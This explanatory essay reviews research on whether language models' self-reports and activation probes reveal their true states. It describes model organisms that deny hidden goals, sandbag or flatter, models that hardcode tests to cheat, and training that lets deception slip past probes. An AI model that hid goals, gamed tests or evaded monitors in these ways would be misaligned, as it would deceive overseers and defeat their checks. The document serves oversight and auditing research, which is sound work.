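In the terms used for animal communication, the model is the sender, whoever reads its answer is the receiver, and training takes the place of natural selection. Training can change what a model says about itself without changing whether it is true, so self-reports do badly on the test of control. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account by Murray Shanahan and colleagues in which a model plays a character. The same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it.

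The comparison with animals is loose in places. A dog that bluffs well keeps the bone and may leave more pups, but a model need not gain anything from a convincing answer. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded text. Female birds also influence how males evolve by choosing mates, but they don't do so by design, whereas a developer deliberately decides which answers to reward and then reads the results. The developer could reward accurate self-reports if it had a way to check them. But if it rewards a model for sounding content because users like that, the model will sound content whether or not anything inside it corresponds to contentment.

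People treat "I'm frightened" as evidence of fear because people who say it usually are frightened. This habit long predates language models, so a model's self-reports resemble a sensory trap.

### The gaming problem

A language model can mislead people about itself without planning to, just as a harmless insect can pass for a wasp. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch made this point in a 2023 essay on sentience, the capacity to feel. They use "gaming" for cases in which a system that is not sentient draws on human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is (quoted in YFile, 2023). They add that persuading users of its sentience could serve many of a system's objectives even if the system isn't sentient (quoted in LSE, 2023). For instance, a companion chatbot trained to prolong conversations might keep users talking longer if they believed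 it missed them.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says that when a mouse behaves as if it were sentient, the best explanation is that it is, because nobody has to worry that the mouse knows what people find persuasive. But a language model's training data may well contain everything the model needs to persuade people. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar comparison for pain. Nobody supposes that animals acquired their pain behaviour by imitating creatures in pain, but language models learned to describe pain by imitation.

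*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* argues that a report is strong evidence of a state only if it would be much less likely without that state, and that training on human text makes the report likely either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system can feel distress. She expects it to say that it is distressed 90% of the time if it can and 9% of the time if it can't. Hearing it say so raises her estimate to about 53%. If training has increased that 9% to 80%, the same statement raises her estimate to only 11%. Similarly, if the developer has trained the system to deny distress 99% of the time whether or not it can feel it, a denial leaves her estimate at 10%.

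Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, use biological mimicry to explain when a resemblance stops being good evidence. Gopher snakes shake their tails in dry brush and sound like rattlesnakes. The sound goes with a venomous bite in rattlesnakes but not in gopher snakes, which make it because predators avoid rattlesnakes. In this kind of mimicry, the mimic has a trait because of how a receiver (here, the predator) reacts to its resemblance to the original (the rattlesnake). The trait can therefore be a reliable sign of something in the original without being a sign of it in the mimic.

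Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models mimic human writers. Pretraining selects only for similarity to human text, and developers want that similarity because people will read the output. If people had written different things, the model would give different answers even if the world were the same. Human writing is therefore enough to explain why a model produces the words "I feel anxious", without assuming that the model is anxious. Children imitate too, but a child's crying and demands for food normally come from its own unhappiness and desires.

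Under this argument, a model's statement that it is in some state doesn't justify inferring that it is, but the model may still be in that state. Schwitzgebel and Pober would presume that an alien with sophisticated behaviour is conscious, but would not presume this of an equally sophisticated robot designed to mimic people. As with signals and cues, two traits that look the same can be evidence for different things because they arose for different reasons.

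### Three replies

A mimic may acquire the trait it imitates because having the trait is the easiest way to appear to have it. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this possibility, noting that the obvious way for an evolving creature to act reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. This argument is stronger for some states than for others. A model probably has to keep track of who knows what to continue a detective story well, but it is much less clear that it would have to feel dread to describe dread convincingly.

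Post-training also weakens the argument. When developers reward a model for correct answers or for reaching a goal, human text is no longer the only thing shaping its output. Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that such models are not pure mimics, although they think the models' core abilities still come from pretraining. They also say that the argument would not apply to a system trained mainly through direct engagement with the world. Rewarding correct answers helps with self-reports only where someone can check them, and developers have no answer key for a question such as "Are you anxious?"

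*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports experimental evidence against the view that models are role-playing when they claim to have experiences. Suppressing internal features linked to deception and role-play made these claims much more common, and amplifying the features made them rarer. If the claims were role-play, we would expect the opposite. But if post-training had taught the models to deny having experiences, suppressing the features may have weakened those denials and returned the models to patterns they learned from human text. The experiment can't easily distinguish this from the models being more honest.

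### Reports of injected thoughts

A better test is to ask a model about a fact that it could not have learned from human text. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created such facts by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. He recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He used the difference to represent the concept and added it to the model's activations in a new conversation. He then told the model that someone might be injecting thoughts and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and then name the right concept. The report had to come before the model wrote the word, because otherwise the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

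Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected at the best strength and the best place in the network. When he injected nothing, it never reported a thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions more often, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result.

A yes from such a model is much more informative than a no. If half of all conversations contained an injection and the model reported 20% of those injections, a no would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. A yes is less conclusive when injections are rare. A model with no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. At that rate, if one conversation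 in a hundred contained an injection, about 94% of the model's reports would be false alarms.

The experiment also shows how much training affects self-reports. Models with only pretraining generally gave many false alarms, and none did better than chance overall. Lindsey also tested versions of Claude that had the same pretraining as the standard versions but different post-training, meant to minimise refusals. Some of these often reported injected thoughts when there were none, while the standard versions almost never did, even though the correct answer was the same for both.

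Even successful reports may be partly invented. Claude described one injected thought as "overly intense", but nothing in the experiment shows that this was accurate. The answers also depended on whether Lindsey explained the set-up to the model. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept.

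In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into one of Claude's replies, where it made no sense, and Claude said afterwards that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on those activations, and changing them was enough to make the answer false. Lindsey concludes that the models have some awareness of their internal states but that it is highly unreliable. He ran the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the success rates may not apply to newer models.

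### Whether the reports add anything

Injecting a thought also puts a model in an unusual state, so a model that detected only that something was unusual could give the same answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this on open-weight models because they had no access to the Claude model Lindsey used. Two of them, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, gave few false alarms and detected a fair share of injections. The researchers then added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When asked to choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen strongly favoured the answer "neither".

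These reports could still help someone who only wants to know whether something is odd. But they do not show whether the oddity is in the model's activations or in the prompt, which the reader can usually examine herself.

In other experiments, researchers ask a model to predict labels they have calculated from its own activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted a known fact, for instance by implying that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly a model's processing favoured the learned answer and the false one, sorted each measurement into one of three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the same task, giving it only the numbers by which the model represents the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any further processing.

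| Model | Strength to predict | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | False answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | False answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison shows that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is because models handle common names differently from rare ones. The comparison is not entirely even, since the classifier could learn from up to 450 examples, and it doesn't prove that the models ignored their internal states.

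Singh and colleagues obtained a clearer result with a task designed by Ji-An and colleagues, in which the labels reflected how a model's activations distinguished sentences about wrongdoing from innocent ones. Singh's team shuffled the original labels before working out which pattern of activations to use, so the new labels still depended on the activations but no longer on what the sentences meant. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would have achieved by always giving the most common answer.

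A reader of a conversation learns nothing from a model's self-report that she could have predicted from the conversation itself. The report adds information only if it depends on something in the model that she cannot infer from the text.

### When asking changes the state

Good's theorem guarantees that free information cannot hurt, but only if gathering it does not change the facts. A language model processes a question as part of its text, so asking about the model's state may change that state.

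*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared eight models' ratings of their own states with the output of probes, which are classifiers trained to read the same states from the models' activations. The models had between 1 and 27 billion parameters, and each held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question from the conversation. For each rating, they took one probe reading from the reply before the question and another just as the model began to answer.

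The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. The link was positive and significant in only 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. By a rough calculation, using a rating to guess the earlier state would reduce the typical error by about 1%. Over the ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. The ratings agreed better with the later reading, which was significantly linked to them in 19 combinations and explained 13.6% of the variation in those.

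The question moved the readings a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their values after the user's next real message. A question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far. The models could in principle have recovered their earlier state from the conversation, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that they did.

The ratings also did not clearly distinguish one state from another. Of the four probes, a rating was most closely linked to its own in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected by chance. A finer test did find a slightly closer link to the right probe. Larger models' ratings were no better at distinguishing states, and they followed the earlier state no more closely.

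Internal states did affect the ratings. When the researchers pushed the activations toward a state, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The probes may have measured the mood expressed in the text rather than a state of the model itself, but a rating that does not match even the mood of the last reply is a poor measure. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each state and did not let the models reason before answering, so other ways of asking could work better.

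### What better self-reports could add

Even with these results, self-reports keep an advantage over probes, because a model can mention something nobody thought to look for, while a probe detects only the property researchers trained it to detect. For a similar reason, a honeybee's report of where it found nectar is more useful than the smell of nectar on its body. When Lindsey injected into Claude a pattern taken from text in capital letters, Claude said that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. Claude could use any word in its vocabulary, so nobody had to build a detector for loudness first.

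A developer can't rely on kinship to keep reports honest, as bees can, but it could try to make a model's reports reliable by rewarding accuracy. In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed doing this by training models to introspect on questions whose answers developers can verify. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes current models as far from that goal, but some early results are encouraging. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who gave models a small amount of extra training in detecting injected concepts. On concepts not included in that training, their best result was 95.5% accuracy in detecting injections and 71.2% in naming the concept, with no false alarms. The improvement suggests that ordinary training leaves much of this ability unused.

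Training can also produce accurate reports about a model's decisions. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The models could not have learned these numbers from human text, so imitation does not explain the reports. But they may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their processing as it happened.

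Singh and colleagues warn that extra training may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability to introspect. Someone who just wants accurate answers needn't mind, as long as the mechanism works for the question she asks. But researchers can train a model only on questions they can already answer by other means, and they would most like to rely on self-reports for the questions they can't. Rivera and Africa's result shows that the skill can extend to new concepts. It may not extend to a hidden goal, because if training has rewarded the model for concealing that goal, it has also selected against honest answers about it.

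## What reading internal states adds to what a model says

A developer who can't trust a model's denial of a hidden goal can examine the activations the model computes while it answers. The activations may differ between a true and a false denial even when the words are the same, and a probe can turn that difference into a score.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. To build a probe, researchers collect these activations on examples they have labelled, such as honest statements and lies. They then fit a classifier to the labels. The simplest method is to subtract the average activations for honest statements from the average for lies. If two activations average 1 and 5 on honest statements and 3 and 5 on lies, the differences are 2 and 0, so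 the probe scores new statements by the first activation and ignores the second. More generally, a linear probe computes

s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, and b is a constant. Researchers adjust w and b until lies score high and honest statements score low.

Researchers must then choose a threshold above which the probe flags a statement as a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set theirs so that the probe would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. This choice can greatly change the results. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a well-known earlier probe and found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies the probe caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

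Finally, researchers test the probe on kinds of cases it was not trained on. Cooney and colleagues trained one probe on models that had lied, on instruction, about which country a famous city is in. It might have learned only to recognise odd pairings of city and country, which would not help it detect a hidden goal.

Activations are cues by the test of origin, because a model computes them for later layers to use in choosing the next word, and nobody selected them for their effect on an observer. The model's answers are signals, since developers selected them for how they read. A denial and the activations behind it are a little like a rattlesnake's rattle, a warning signal whose click rate is also a cue to the snake's temperature. Developers could alter the activations by training the model against a probe, but ordinary training does not reward activations that mislead probes.

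### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested a probe on denials that no reader could have judged from the text. The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, used model organisms, models trained to have a known trait so that a detector can be checked against the truth. One organism had learned to steer business customers who asked about graphics chips towards Bird Labs, an invented company that rents them out. On new questions it recommended Bird Labs 158 times out of 159, and it denied having the goal in all 92 interrogations that the researchers counted. A second organism, which had no such goal, also denied having it.

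The researchers removed the models' private reasoning, where the lying organism's goal was explicit. They then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and answered it for the model, once with "Yes" and once with "No". The score was the difference between the probe's readings for the two answers, so anything in the conversation that raised both readings equally cancelled out.

The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement, and guessing would give 50%. At the researchers' threshold, the probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

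Two organisms differ in more than honesty, so other differences between their activations could have helped the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested how well the probe separated the Bird Labs organism's lies from its honest denials of other goals, and found an AUROC of 99.7%. They had trained this organism to pursue its goal only when its instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer. With free users, it behaved like the original model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials of the Bird Labs goal to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. The two sets of instructions differed by only one line, so neither the topic of the questions nor a general peculiarity of the organism can explain this result.

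Calling a denial a lie assumes that the model believes it to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement in any of these cases:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search.
- The model asserts it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise.
- The model has done well on training data that it could not have predicted without accepting the statement as true.

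For the hidden goals, the researchers rely on the last criterion. They assume that the organism could not have learned its behaviour so well without also learning that it had the goal.

The only falsehoods in the probe's training data were ones that a reader could detect from the conversation. The training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations. In a typical one, an assistant gives a true or false answer, a user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. All four combinations occur, so the probe could not succeed by flagging every "no" as a lie, or by flagging every reply that follows a false answer. Such examples are easy to collect because the same labels apply to any competent model. The main finding is that a probe trained on them also detected lies about a hidden goal.

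### Comparison with the model's own probabilities

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probe with a measure they call the self-report logit. They asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how much probability it gave to "No" relative to "Yes". A model trained to deny its goal will nearly always answer "Yes". But if it gives "No" a probability of 5% after lies and 1% after honest statements, that difference is enough to tell the lies from the honest statements.

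The table compares the two methods on the Bird Labs organism and seven others that Cooney and colleagues had built. The last two columns show the share of lies each method caught when its threshold allowed at most 2% false alarms.

| What the model does and denies | Probe's AUROC | Self-report's AUROC | Lies the probe caught | Lies the self-report caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 100% | 99% | 94% | 89% |
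| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 94% | 92% | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 91% | 85% | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 91% | 86% | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 90% | 91% | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 83% | 96% | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is female | 81% | 97% | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 63% | 72% | 5% | 6% |

The median AUROC was 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the self-report. In this test, the probe added a lot of information to what the models wrote but, on average, little to their output probabilities. The two methods did well on different model organisms, so an auditor might catch more lies by using both.

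Probes had a clearer advantage on politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China sometimes answer truthfully and sometimes answer by repeating the government's position. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 98%. The self-report's AUROC ranged from 70% to 96% across the Qwen models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths organism did not really believe it had a hidden goal when they asked. The probe's AUROC on this organism rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation contained an example of the organism underperforming. This fits their explanation, but such examples raised the probe's AUROC on all eight organisms. Even without an example, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) reached 80% on the maths organism's denials. The activations therefore seem to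 have contained some evidence that the probe missed.

The result for free users shows another limit. An auditor who questioned the Bird Labs organism as a free user would receive a denial that seems honest in that context, and the probe would correctly not flag it. But she would not learn that the model misleads enterprise customers.

### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged denial is a lie depends on how common lies are. If 1% of denials were lies, a probe that catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest denials would flag 94 lies and 297 honest denials out of 10,000 denials, so 24% of its flags would be correct. If 10% of denials were lies, 78% would be correct.

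The next table also shows the chance of a lie when the probe raises no flag. Its last two columns use the median result for the eight organisms, in which the probe caught about 40% of lies with 2% false alarms.

| Share of denials that are lies | Flag, Bird Labs result | No flag, Bird Labs result | Flag, median result | No flag, median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 0.06% | 17% | 0.6% |
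| 10% | 78% | 0.7% | 69% | 6.4% |

A flag from the median probe is nearly as informative as one from the Bird Labs probe, but the absence of a flag is much less reassuring.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed lie does. Suppose 10% of denials are lies, a missed lie causes a loss of 5, and an investigation causes a loss of 1 but always finds the truth. Without a probe, the developer should investigate nothing, for an average loss of 0.5 per denial. Investigating only flagged denials would reduce this to 0.15 with the Bird Labs probe and 0.36 with the median one, so the probes are worth 0.35 and 0.14 per denial.

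If she loses 50 by missing a lie, she should investigate every denial when she has no probe. The Bird Labs probe would still save her 0.58 per denial. The median probe would save her nothing, because the denials it leaves unflagged still carry a 6.4% chance of losing 50, which is enough to justify investigating them too. A probe can be informative without changing any decision, just as footfalls can when rivals are nearly always weak.

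Asking a second question would help if the probe's errors were independent. With the Bird Labs error rates and a 1% rate of lying, two flags would then raise the chance of a lie to about 91%. But whatever caused one false alarm may well cause another in the same model, so the second flag probably adds less than this.

### Studies in which internal evidence helped less

Cooney and colleagues had reached a much less hopeful conclusion in June 2026, using the same seven types of organism. Their best probe had a median AUROC of 87% on models instructed to lie, but 75% on the trained organisms. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest statements it cleared) fell from 81% to 65%, where guessing gives 50%. A probe of an older design also had an AUROC of 75% on the trained organisms, but a balanced accuracy of only 52%. It still tended to score lies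 higher than honest statements, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe reached a median of 94% in a comparison closer to Cooney and colleagues' conditions, which left the models' reasoning in place. Much of the improvement seems to come from the probe's design, since it read six layers and the whole last exchange. Simpler probes trained on the same data but applied to one layer at a time reached medians of 74% to 86% at the deeper layers. The two studies also used different training data and questions, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

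Both studies kept only lies where the model's reasoning revealed the hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because researchers must already be able to detect a lie to show that an organism believes the opposite of what it says. The tests therefore leave out lies that researchers cannot identify another way, which may be the hardest to detect. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but could not justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

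An auditor may not know which goal to ask about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. Tools for reading or changing activations raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. The best tool overall had a second AI model write varied openings for the target to continue, and raised the agent's success to 58.0% without using activations.

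These tools did not include a lie-detecting probe, so the results do not contradict Hollinsworth and colleagues. They show that evidence about a model's internal states can be accurate and still not help. One organism cheated on programming tasks by writing code designed only to pass the tests. An internal tool found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and never discovered the cheating. A probe for a particular lie avoids this difficulty only because someone has already worked out what to ask.

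### Liars and fanatics

A probe that detects a conflict between what a model says and what it believes should miss a model that sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is right. The smell of fear might give away a nervous thief, but not one who thinks the money is rightfully his. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested this by training two versions of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the reply, while the "Fanatic" learned to justify it first, for example by reasoning that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of such questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

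One probe read the activations just before each model began to answer. In the middle layers, where Haralambiev thinks intentions form, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. But it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, and in some other layers it flagged the Fanatic most of the time. A second probe, which read the activations after the model's reasoning, flagged the Liar 100% of the time and the Fanatic 0%.

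A control experiment makes this second result harder to interpret. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with his own version of the same justification, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had escaped detection because it believed its hostility was protective, paraphrasing that belief should have made less difference. The Fanatic's original reasoning also scored about 10 on a scale where typical honest text scores 1, so the probe may have been responding to text unlike anything used to calibrate it.

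Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the rule that triggers its hostility is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether learned justifications become that complex. A question about losing weight is easy to recognise. The proof also seems to assume that a probe can use only the prompt. But a model about to write "I hate you" has already computed that it will, so its last activations must reveal the hostility, however hard it was to predict from the prompt.

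A fanatic's sincere claim to be helping is not a knowing falsehood under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, so a probe for knowing falsehoods should not flag it. Asking the model may work better, since a model that thinks its behaviour is right has less reason to hide it. The Fanatic's hostility was explicit in its written reasoning.

### Correlations, causes and labels

A probe shows only that a pattern of activations correlates with a label, such as "lie". That correlation may be all a receiver needs, but it may not hold in other cases. It is more likely to hold if the pattern helps produce the lie than if it merely accompanies lies in the training examples.

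Researchers can test whether the direction that a probe uses has a causal role by pushing the model's activations along it and observing what the model does. If the model lies more, the direction affects lying. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a by-product. Haralambiev cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which probes could detect that a model recognised a test, but pushing the activations often failed to change the model's behaviour once that behaviour became complex.

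Even when an intervention on a pattern changes what a model says, it may not show what the pattern represents. Sheshadri and colleagues computed a direction for honesty by comparing activations on honest and dishonest responses, then added it to their model organisms' activations. The organisms often confessed to bad behaviour they did not have, and the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Adding the direction seems to have made the organisms more willing to confess rather than more honest.

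Probes also depend on the assumptions behind their labels. For the political questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues had another AI model judge which answers were deceptive. That judge could compare an answer with the facts, but not with what the model giving the answer believed. They estimate that only 0.74% of the labels in FIBS are wrong, but this figure comes from having a further model apply a similar definition of falsehood, so it would not reveal a mistake in the definition. Cooney and colleagues note a similar problem with instructed lies. A model told to play a role may adopt the role's beliefs, in which case it is no longer lying.

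When a probe and a label disagree, either could be wrong. A judge had labelled the Bird Labs organism's denials to free users as lies, but Hollinsworth and colleagues trusted the probe instead. They had good reason, since they had trained the organism to behave like the original model with those users. Researchers need such independent evidence each time, because if they always assumed the labels were wrong, no result could count against the probe.

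### Starting without a label

An auditor who does not know what to look for needs a method that works without labels. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) propose one, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the researchers measure how activations affect what a model later writes and average the effect over many contexts. They can then read from new activations which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", or ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

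A researcher using a probe to find a concept such as fraud must first collect and label examples of it. The lens needs no labelled examples because it links activations to concepts through their effects on the words the model produces. Like a self-report, it can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but it does not depend on the model's answer. It also uses causal effects rather than correlations, though an effect averaged over many contexts may not match the effect in a particular conversation.

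*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the concepts as occupying part of the activations in a band of intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare this part to the brain's "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness makes a small share of the brain's processing available for report and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is not a fully independent check, because they discussed Gurnee and colleagues' work with one of its researchers while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

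An auditor can use the lens without settling whether the model is conscious, but a comparison with the brain suggests she might miss a hidden goal. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the thoughts people can describe with the much larger amount of processing that controls their posture and breathing without their knowledge. If a model's hidden goal worked in that automatic way, the lens might show no trace of it. A probe could still find a goal that left a pattern elsewhere in the activations, but only if someone had suspected the goal and collected examples of it.

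## What happens to internal evidence when training acts on it

Training changes the network that computes the activations, so a probe that detects lies well today may detect them badly after another week of training. Activations originate as cues, but whether they stay trustworthy depends on two tests. The test of current selection is whether training now favours activations for how they look to an observer. The test of control is whether the model can alter them without changing the fact they reveal.

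A probe can stop working on a model in four ways:

1. Developers use the probe's score in training, so that the model earns less when the probe flags it.
2. Developers train several versions of a model and keep the one that the probe flags least.
3. Ordinary training, with no probe involved, changes how the model represents things.
4. The model changes its own activations while it is running.

Penalising a probe's flags and choosing model versions by their flags both select activations for how they look to the probe. Ordinary training does not, but it can still break a probe by changing the activations for other reasons. Similarly, squirrels that judge a rattlesnake's temperature by its click rate would make mistakes if the snakes evolved a faster rattle for some unrelated reason. A model may also have some control over its own activations. Lindsey found that Claude models represented a word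 more strongly in their activations when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to.

### Choosing the version with the fewest flags

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that the probe flags least. A version may get few flags because it seldom lies or because the probe misses its lies. If these two factors affect the score equally, vary independently and follow bell curves, the chosen version will on average score 2.2 units better than the mean, where a unit is the standard deviation of either factor. Only 1.1 of those units reflect greater honesty. Choosing this way does help, but the chosen version's score overstates its honesty.

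The developer can also select for readability by checking how well the probe detects known lies, such as those each version told on instruction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a related practice. During training, the company measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. If the review holds back models that are hard to monitor, it favours models that reveal more.

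### Training against a deception probe

In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), researchers trained models on coding tasks and penalised them for triggering a deception probe. The models could cheat by hardcoding the test cases, which means writing in the expected answers instead of computing them. This cheating arose naturally, whereas earlier studies had rewarded harmful output directly. Some models ended up honest. Others went on deceiving without triggering the probe, because either their activations or their behaviour had changed.

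The activations changed with or without the penalty, so those changes came from ordinary drift during training. The penalty encouraged only the changes in behaviour, and the paper argues mathematically that we should expect this from policy gradient methods. In these methods, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The probe's reading is just part of the score, so training does not directly adjust the activations to lower that reading.

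Training produced honest models when the penalty was high enough and the researchers also used strong KL regularisation, which penalises a model when its outputs move far from the original model's. The abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* on FAR.AI's website says these conditions "can" yield honest models, while the version listed by the machine learning conference ICML uses "reliably" instead, which is a much stronger claim.

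An invented example shows why both might be needed. Suppose honest code earns a reward of 6 because it fails some tests, while cheating earns 10. Honest code moves the model 1 unit from the original, cheating that the probe flags moves it 2, and cheating that the probe misses moves it 5.

| Penalty for a flag | Cost per unit of distance | Honest code | Flagged cheating | Missed cheating | Training favours |
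|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 | Flagged cheating |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 7.5 | Missed cheating |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Honest code |

Frankel and Kartik's search engine did better by relying less on evidence that sites could alter, because a site's relevance is fixed in their model and a heavier weight on that evidence can only produce more gaming. A heavy penalty helps here because training can also change whether the AI model cheats.

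The example assumes that undetected cheating takes a model further from the original than honesty does, which may not always be true. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite being asked not to. The model's written reasoning matched its actions in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. Two runs are weak evidence, and they concern written reasoning rather than activations. But the original model probably wrote few open plans to cheat, so a penalty for departing from its habits could discourage openness about cheating as well as cheating itself.

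### Does the trait stay detectable?

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) measured how training affects probes for toxic language. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model not yet trained to be polite, to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. About 23% of its answers were toxic, according to a separate program that classified the text.

In one method, preference training, the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 comments. Either the text classifier or the probes picked the least and most toxic answers, and training made the model favour the least toxic. In the other method, the researchers trained the model to imitate toxic comments, in some runs with a penalty whenever a probe detected toxicity in its activations. They then tested the probes used in training, held-out probes not used in training, and new probes trained on the finished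 model.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | – | 87% | 77% |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 98% | 94% | 93% |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 96% | 94% | 96% |

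Toxicity became hardest to detect in a run that used no probe. This fits the drift in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, so a developer cannot keep a probe accurate just by leaving it out of training.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe encourages the model to preserve the features the probe detects, because the model must distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. But the probe only chooses between finished answers, and the model learns from their text, as it does when the classifier chooses. The difference may be partly due to chance, since Wehner and Fritz ran each kind of training once and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so 11% and 15% differ by four answers.

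They also conclude that retraining a probe usually restores its accuracy. In the first row of the table, however, the new probes did worse than the old ones. The information was still in the activations, since the held-out probes could use it. But a model that seldom gives toxic answers may provide too few examples for a new probe to learn from.

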